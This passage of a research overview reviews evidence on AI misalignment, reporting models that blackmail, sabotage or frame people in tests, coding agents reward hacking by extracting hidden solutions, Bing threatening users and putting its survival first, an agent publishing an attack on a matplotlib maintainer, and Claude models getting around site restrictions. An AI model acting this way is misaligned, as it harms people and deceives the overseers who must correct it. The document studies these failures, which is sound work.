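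To test that idea, they taught a model 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the falsehood. The other described a whole world in which the falsehood was true, so that the model came closer to believing it. The instructions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This partly fits the persona account, because training a model to say what it represents as false is similar to training it to lie, and signs of dishonesty increased inside the models trained on wrong answers. But measures of persona traits in the training data did not predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

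*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Fine-tuning does weaken it somewhat, since even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse bad requests. But a model that had merely lost its safety training would not obviously start advocating human extinction when asked a neutral question, and weakened safety training alone does not explain why the course-material version of the code did so little harm to GPT-4o.

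Which account is right remains unsettled, and they may all be partly right. They have different implications for how often broad misalignment will arise outside a laboratory. If it takes thousands of examples of an assistant acting maliciously, careful developers can avoid it. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If a clumsy update to a model's factual knowledge can also cause misalignment, the danger is harder to detect. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the false-fact data, compared with at least 76% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice.

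Wang and colleagues also trained models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. So even a fault that spreads narrowly can affect behaviors that matter for controlling stronger systems.

### Undoing the damage

Researchers can still retrain, switch off or discard all the models in these experiments. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with just 200 examples of good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise notes several quick ways to realign such models.

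Other remedies have worked only partly or not at all. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which raised its misaligned rate from zero to 40.7%. Steering its internal activity towards honesty cut the rate to 20–25%. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the bad character out of a model's parameters after training, and all three failed. In one case, about 97% of the relevant structure reappeared where Nadaf had removed it.

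Later training on good examples may also hide a fault without removing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that after such training a model can pass general tests but still misbehave on prompts that resemble its original bad training. The figure of 200 examples is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers may not have tested the prompts that would expose the fault.

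These failures differ from the resistance that MIRI predicts. Nadaf's edits failed because they targeted the wrong part of a complicated system, not because the model noticed and resisted them. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about whether faults share mechanisms, but very little about whether people could correct a system that tried to stop them.

### Whether good behaviour spreads

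The opposite question, whether narrow fixes spread, matters at least as much for anyone who hopes that work on present harms will help with later ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, faced this question after earlier tests in which Claude models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed an engineer after learning from company emails that he was about to wipe them and was having an affair.

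*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. Such training had worked well enough for chatbots, but the good behaviour did not carry over reliably to agents that use tools and act on their own.

The team tried to close the gap by further training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. In separate tests, they measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

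| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI faces similar dilemmas and avoids the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice | 3 million | About 1% |

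The weak result for the first set of examples is the most surprising. All of the roughly 10,000 transcripts showed an AI declining a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the rate fell by only a third. Showing the reasons worked much better. With a small fraction of the text, the advice examples worked as well as the largest set, even though the AI in them only advises a user who faces a dilemma and never faces one itself.

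The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on cases like the test. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But much of the problem remained where the test did not detect it. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

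Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that the tests miss.

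OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method, training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs partway through its development. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In realistic tests with chats and agents, the kind of document used made no substantial difference.

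The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the companies used different models, documents and tests. They may differ because Anthropic's documents describe Claude specifically, which gives later training a detailed character to build on. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. As with the insecure code, the effect of the same training examples can depend on how the model interprets them.

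In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models and now puts much of its effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including real incidents. The remark is consistent with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that spread well, but they found them by trying many variants, and the obvious method failed.

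About 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers on many subjects, while 10,000 examples of resisting temptation barely helped Claude resist nearly the same temptation. These results don't show that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good, because the models and tests were different. Wang and colleagues also needed only 200 good examples to suppress the damage from bad ones. Training that restores a model's earlier character may be much easier than training that extends this character to new situations.

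### Doxxing

No published experiment seems to directly test whether training a model to violate people's privacy makes it broadly misaligned. The closest evidence suggests the reverse, that a model misaligned for other reasons may be more willing to violate privacy. Domingues and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues observed this in models trained on insecure code, which tended to become controlling and to violate privacy.

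Researchers could fairly easily test whether training a model to violate privacy makes it misaligned more broadly. They could train one model to give fictional people's home addresses to users who say they want to frighten those people, and a second model to give the same addresses to users whom those people had invited to visit. If only the first model became misaligned on unrelated questions, training on privacy violations would resemble training on insecure code in its effects. Privacy is not among the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measure, but they designed their benchmark so that others can add behaviours and training data.

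Whether a fault like Grok's would spread is hard to predict. Futurism's requests for addresses gave no sign of good or bad intent, so training on such exchanges might teach a model to act as a malicious assistant, a careless one or simply a tool for looking up addresses. xAI may also have done no such training. If it just never taught Grok to refuse these requests, there was no harmful training whose effects could spread, and the leak is not evidence of a wider fault in the model.

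The Anthropic experiments suggest that the usual remedy will not spread very far either. A chatbot trained on thousands of refusals to give out addresses may learn to refuse those requests and little else. Examples that explain why a frightened person might need to keep an address private could improve its responses more widely, perhaps even to requests that never mention an address. Nobody appears to have tested this extrapolation from blackmail to privacy.

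The gap between chats and agents may already affect privacy. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused Chen and colleagues' direct requests to profile people but rarely refused inside their agent. This may be partly because its safety training covered chats better than agents, but splitting up the task could have had the same effect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, which neither explanation predicts.

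## Experiments on whether failures become more systematic as models improve

The paperclip machine is dangerous partly because it pursues the same goal every day. People would have a much better chance of stopping it if it made paperclips on Monday and did something else on Tuesday. Present language models often look more like this inconsistent machine, and may make two different mistakes when given the same hard question twice. If failures stay this erratic as models improve, a superintelligence might cause disasters more like industrial accidents than a planned takeover.

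In *The Hot Mess of AI*, research for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how systematic models' failures are. They gave models the same tasks many times and calculated how much of the error was the same from one attempt to the next.

### Bias and variance

They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

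Suppose two models each write a program many times, and ten automatic tests check every version. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Model A always passes the same eight tests and always fails the other two. Model B has an 80% chance of passing each test on each attempt. Both fail a fifth of the tests on average, but the errors have a different make-up:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
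|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 |

With pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass a failed test on another attempt. Trying again would fix 80% of model B's failures and none of model A's.

Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks in this way. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Two other versions produced similar results.

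### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered science questions from GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU, tried to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

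Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, if hard questions both take longer and produce more scattered mistakes. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts did about as well on average as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

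By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more opportunity to notice their own mistakes. Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

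The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

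The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their example, in the blog post about the study, is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### The argument on LessWrong

Within days, a LessWrong user called RobertM published *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM accepts that incoherence may rise with the length of a task, but thinks the results show that it tends to fall with model size. For Gemma 3, it fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", which suggests a confused mind, when the study measured only the share of error that came from variance. A highly capable model with very little error would still count as extremely incoherent if nearly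 all of that error were variance.

One of the researchers agreed with some of this, replying that the name had caused confusion and that parts of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper and revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". But they defended the paper's main argument. They argued that measurements across many model sizes are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, and that a wrong goal would be less dangerous if it varied between copies of a model and over time.

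On the reasoning-length result, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may make only one or two of the available answers look plausible, while a long argument could support almost any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, not the models. Dividing the attempts at each question into two halves doesn't rule this out. This explanation fits the coding results less naturally, since there is no list of answers to choose from, though long attempts at a bug might also leave room for more kinds of mistake.

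The name change was an improvement, but the paper's conclusion about superintelligence still goes well beyond its evidence. The link with reasoning length appeared across very different tasks, but the evidence on model size comes from fairly small open models and an artificial exercise.

### Wrong answers and wrong goals

Most of the study's tasks have a correct answer, which the researchers needed to measure bias, but such tasks make it hard to learn much about goals. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry may give the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30. Its error is all bias, but it is no more misaligned than Dung's bad chess program. RobertM makes the same complaint about the bowl experiment, in which the smaller models missed the lowest point because they were unable to reach it.

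Variance is also hard to interpret. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) notes that a perfectly coherent model can give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. When the Hot Mess researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set. Sonnet 4 may have been confused or may simply have had no settled preference.

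The formula can also make a steady goal look like noise. Suppose a model sabotages one in a hundred runs of the same task, always for the same purpose. Its average score is 0.01 below perfect, so bias² is 0.0001, variance is 0.0099, and error-incoherence is 99%.

The researcher who defended the paper replied that a deceptive AI would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want, which would show up as bias. This is true if the AI acts on its goal whenever a test gives it a reason to. If it behaves well until it has a real chance of taking over, as MIRI fears, that goal will cause neither bias nor variance on ordinary tests. A better test would put models in situations where they can do what the developer wants but might have learned to want something else.

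### Newer models

The models in the Hot Mess study date from 2025, and results from newer models are also inconclusive. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the fewest different routes and had the highest accuracy, but 61% of its errors came from questions it consistently got wrong, compared with 25% for the older Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote over three attempts improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because one bad early step often committed an agent to the wrong answer.

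Gemini 3 Pro, which is also newer than Llama, was less accurate than Llama, so this is not clear evidence that better models fail more systematically. Mehta also found that the automatic marking had created some of the apparent errors. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Marking errors like this make a model that gives the same correct answer every time look systematically wrong.

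*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), by contrast, found that agents which can do a task often fail because a random choice takes them off the usual route to the solution. Each step off that route made the next step about 23 percentage points more likely to be off it too. That fits the Hot Mess result for long tasks, because small random mistakes lead to more mistakes. Errors can therefore look random if the early mistakes differ between runs, and systematic if the early mistakes are the same. Counting random and systematic errors as one quantity hides this, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues more generally that "incoherence" lumps together problems with different causes and remedies.

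*An Investigation of Model Coherence* rates leading models highly on its coherence test, but finds that models fine-tuned on narrow behaviours contradict themselves badly when asked again. Models trained on insecure code and similar data may therefore be poor examples of a consistently malicious AI, even when they recommend wiping out humanity. This agrees with Costa and Vicente's finding that such training makes a model's characters less stable. The paper acknowledges that the leading models' high scores do not prove they are coherent.

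### Whether an incoherent superintelligence would be safe

The Hot Mess conclusion may not be very comforting even if it is right. One reply in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, which discusses an earlier version of the theory, is that people sabotage themselves all the time and still control the earth, including the fate of the gorillas. A commenter on RobertM's post suspects that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable.

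Variance does make long plans harder to carry out. If a plan has 500 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining it, the plan succeeds less than 1% of the time. If that chance falls to 0.1%, the plan succeeds about 61% of the time, even if all the remaining mistakes are random. The success of a takeover therefore depends on how many mistakes an AI makes and whether it can recover from them. An AI could become much better at carrying out a plan while the share of its mistakes that are random stays the same or rises.

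AI companies are working hard to reduce those mistakes because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. The researchers reply that this pressure reduces total error without favouring either kind. That may be true, but their measure leaves out successful attempts, and the main worry would be a model that successfully pursued a wrong goal for a week.

Random faults that cause present-day harms can be harder to repair than systematic ones. A developer who checks will catch a chatbot that always gives out a certain person's address, but a chatbot that does so once in a thousand requests has about a 90% chance of passing a check of 100 requests. Random faults may still be manageable, because the developer can add a filter or run more checks, and the chatbot, unlike the superintelligence MIRI fears, isn't trying to stop them.

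### Reward hacking

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's average difference from what its training rewarded, and the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developer intended. They expect the first part to shrink, along with variance, as models become more capable, but the second to remain, because better learning does not correct a bad target. The blog post therefore recommends worrying relatively more about reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

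OpenAI's boat that circled for points is an old example of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, describes a stranger one from this year. OpenAI had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the reward system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned them excessively. The error was harmless, but it was systematic and came directly from the training target.

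Reward hacking by coding agents is more deliberate. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also estimates how long a human would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

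Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, followed cheating across generations of models. They used language models to audit the full record of successful attempts, and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test to improve its result. The most common trick was to find the official solution in a project's saved history. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose steeply and then collapsed:

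| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Differences in which tasks the models passed do not fully explain the fall, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Some of the fall may come from the test conditions, since the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to saved solutions. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in bad behaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. That is less likely here because copying a saved solution leaves traces in the record, though an auditor could miss a subtler method.

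Cheating also depends heavily on opportunity. Fable 5's cheating rate was 73% on SWE-bench Pro but only 1.5% on another coding test, Terminal-Bench. Developers can therefore prevent much of it by closing loopholes. Luo and colleagues repaired three cases. Blocking one route to the answer sometimes left another open, but none of the new attempts they evaluated got past the final repairs.

Other studies disagree about whether capable models cheat more:

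- Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared results on visible tests with results on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.
- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with different models preferring different tricks.
- Rogero cites two further studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, although GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other.

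So reward hacking does not always increase with capability, and developers seem able to reduce it. This makes release and repair look more promising than it would from the figures for Fable 5 and Sol alone.

It is less clear whether a model that cheats has a wrong goal. Telling models not to cheat may barely help. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

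According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the goal more directly by giving versions of o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the automatic grader would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, and did so more as its training progressed. This is closer to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal than anything in the exam results, but the goal of scoring well on the current task is still much narrower than a long-term plan to gain power.

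Rogero reports that learning to cheat in training made Anthropic's models more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced these effects, as the course-material framing had done with insecure code. The remedy is incomplete, and researchers do not fully understand why it works.

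The Hot Mess method could help show how steady such goals are. Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any attempt at it involved cheating, so their rates don't show whether a model cheats every time or only occasionally. Researchers could run each task 30 times with the same loophole open and measure how often the model uses it, then close the loophole and see whether the model finds another way to cheat. Because the model could also do the task honestly, the results would be better evidence of what it is trying to do than repeated exam answers are.

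## Incidents in which deployed agents acted against people or rules

The agents that cheated on coding tests harmed nobody outside the tests. In February 2026, an agent working on real software publicly attacked a man who had rejected its code. Nobody has established whether the agent acted on its own.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had found a small change that might make the library faster. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he could have made the change in less time than it took to describe and test it, but left it as practice for new programmers. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the code instead, and Shambaugh rejected it because Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions.

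The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, dated 11 February. It had researched Shambaugh and written about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice, with some obvious factual errors. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a short summary with the same title as Shambaugh's account, quotes the comment posted with the link: "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

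Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than his own account of the incident. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code from a human too. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

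Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew the writer was an AI agent, so he did not have to worry about a violent stranger, and he had already removed his details from data brokers. Someone less careful could have fared worse, because an agent might also have found and published their home address. Grok had given out home addresses on request.

### The operator's account and the personality file

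The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

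The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and claims that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh, which begins with "if".

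Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended with its own accounts and files. One of those files describes the agent's personality. Rathbun's file described the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God". It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not stand down or let anyone intimidate it when it was right. The file had one rule: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

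That rule would have covered Shambaugh's home address. It did little to protect him from an attack on his public work, because the ban on being an asshole is vague and other lines encouraged the agent to fight back.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary Rathbun's file is. It contains a plain description of a character to play, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. The file may have brought out the kind of bad character that Nadaf studied, but nobody has examined the models Rathbun used.

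It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like a language model's work. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Either the operator or the agent could have written the most combative lines.

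### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The 5% is the best supported of these figures. Shambaugh examined the account's activity log and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The rejected code, the attack and the apology all came in that period, and the attack came eight hours after it began. The long posts also appeared too close together for a person to have researched and written them by hand. Shambaugh still allows for a hoax, partly because researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

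The division between 75% and 20% is much less secure, because an agent that works for 59 hours can still receive one short order from its operator. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, Shambaugh says that the attack took up only an hour or two of that time, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of it. The operator's denial is weak evidence, since a guilty operator would probably deny it too. In Shambaugh's copy, one line of the denial lacks a "not" and literally reads as an admission of telling the agent what to say, though this is presumably a slip. The agent's blog contains a matching copy of most of the personality file, but the operator could post there too.

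The apology is somewhat better evidence that the agent acted on its own, because an operator who wanted to cause trouble would probably have ordered further attacks, and there were none. But one reader of Shambaugh's blog thinks the attack was too unlike the agent's other posts to be its own work, and suspects an operator who identified with the character and took its rejection personally. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but notes that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) files the case under a heading that includes "allegedly".

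Shambaugh argues that the answer makes little difference to the public. If an agent will do this unprompted, someone can also make it do so deliberately, and one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. That seems right for the victims. One commenter on his blog reports having to delete a social media page because a stalker had targeted it with 300 bots.

The remedy, however, depends on whether the operator ordered the attack. If so, the main problem is that people can run such agents anonymously. If the agent acted alone, tracing the operator would help only afterwards, and preventing another attack would require a better-behaved model or a rule that a human must approve each post.

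### Misuse, carelessness or misalignment

In the grid of cause and size, the attack counts as harm to individuals, but its cause is uncertain. It was misuse if the operator directed it, but it may not have been misalignment even if the operator did not.

Rathbun's apology shows that it could write politely, so lack of skill does not explain the attack. But Dung's definition of misalignment depends on what a system's designers want, and Rathbun's two sets of designers may have wanted different things. The companies that trained its models presumably did not want it to harass people. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when asked through their websites, though a commenter objects that an operator would not ask for a "hit piece". An operator might instead ask for an emotional reply to discrimination, and the model might write it.

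The operator wanted a useful programmer but gave the agent, or at least let it use, a file instructing it never to back down when it was right. So the attack may have been misalignment from the companies' point of view and carelessness from the operator's. xAI may have been similarly careless with Grok.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent was pursuing a goal. It may have been trying to get its code accepted and attacked Shambaugh because he was blocking it, which would be a small example of the behaviour MIRI predicts. Or it may have been imitating the angry posts people write about maintainers they consider unfair. It already had instructions to blog about its work, a combative character to play and a rejection to write about, so publishing a post required no special initiative.

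Rathbun's later behaviour fits imitation slightly better. An agent determined to change matplotlib would probably have kept up the pressure or tried something more effective, whereas Rathbun apologised and moved on to other projects. This is weak evidence, because the operator's advice to be more professional may have prompted the apology. Under Shambaugh's odds, the probability of misalignment is therefore at most 75%, and it is lower if some of the cases in which the agent acted alone were really due to the operator's carelessness.

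### Who could have answered for the attack

At least four parties contributed to what happened, and each was hard to hold to account:

| Party | Contribution | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set up the agent, told it to respond without asking and left it running | Came forward only anonymously, with an account that nobody could check |
| Model providers | Supplied the models that wrote the agent's posts | The operator switched between several, so no company saw everything the agent did |
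| Developers of OpenClaw | Supplied software that lets agents run unattended and edit their own personality | The operator ran it on a separate virtual machine and could change its instructions |
| GitHub, the code-sharing site | Hosted the agent's account and blog | The account did not reveal who ran it, and deleting it would have destroyed the public record |

Shambaugh contrasts this with the false quotations. Ars Technica had good reason to correct its mistake, because it had a reputation to protect and more than 1,300 people commented on its statement. Rathbun had no comparable reason, and for six days nobody could find the person behind it.

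He wants rules that would require AI agents to identify themselves, make their operators traceable and liable, and make platforms enforce this. Such rules would be hardest to apply to open models running on people's own computers, where no AI company can refuse a request or suspend an account. Another option is to build restrictions into the agent software. A commenter who is developing a rival system points out that Rathbun's only safeguard was the personality file. A separate program could have held the post until a human approved it.

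Rathbun's own comment on responsibility was confused. The agent claimed to have deployed itself, and argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions, but an operator can also switch it off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the account became inactive. Nothing suggests that the agent resisted, so the operator seems to have caused the six-day delay.

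### Bing's threats and the Philadelphia tip

Chatbots sent hostile messages to particular people long before they had much ability to act on them. In February 2023, Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would put its own survival first. It also threatened to expose and ruin a philosopher. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

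The Bing case is easier to classify as misalignment than the Rathbun case. Microsoft clearly wanted a polite chatbot, Bing could be one, and no operator had given it a file about standing its ground. Its threats were also less harmful, because it could search the web and reply to users but could not publish anything about them. Rathbun had a blog and an account on a site that programmers use every day. The greater harm in 2026 may therefore reflect better tools and less supervision, and is not evidence that newer models are more hostile.

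A case in Philadelphia shows that an agent can also do something alarming without apparent hostility. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and Claude sent the police a tip about it. In the tip, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect.

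Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms in general. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the tip was an accident made possible by careless instructions. But a false tip about a murder is arguably destructive, so Claude may also have broken one of its rules.

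Claude sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website, but the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated tests and informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

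Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other incidents from the company's tests and internal work. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

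Rathbun's attack looks more like persistence than the police tip does, because Shambaugh had blocked Rathbun's code, while nothing was blocking Claude when it made up a witness. Some of the other incidents were simple mistakes too. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic was much easier to hold to account than Rathbun's anonymous operator. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on the day Anthropic published its findings, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. But the police had not noticed the tip, and learned of it only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them.

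In a more serious incident, also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to The Pulse of NH, and California brought its own suit in November.

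### How often such things happen

The Rathbun case is well documented and, unless it was a hoax, is enough on its own to show that an agent running on an ordinary-looking personality file can research someone and publish an attack on them. A developer might otherwise have dismissed that possibility as science fiction.

Case reports can't show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents had code rejected that month and moved on. Some cases are also more likely to be noticed than others. Shambaugh understood what had happened to him and had time to write about it, whereas the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for more than two months. OpenAI has published several incidents of its own, including one in which a model used an access key without permission and then invented missing data. According to Refresher's *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila*,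 a Czech news report, the company cautioned that these cases were not evidence that such behaviour is common.

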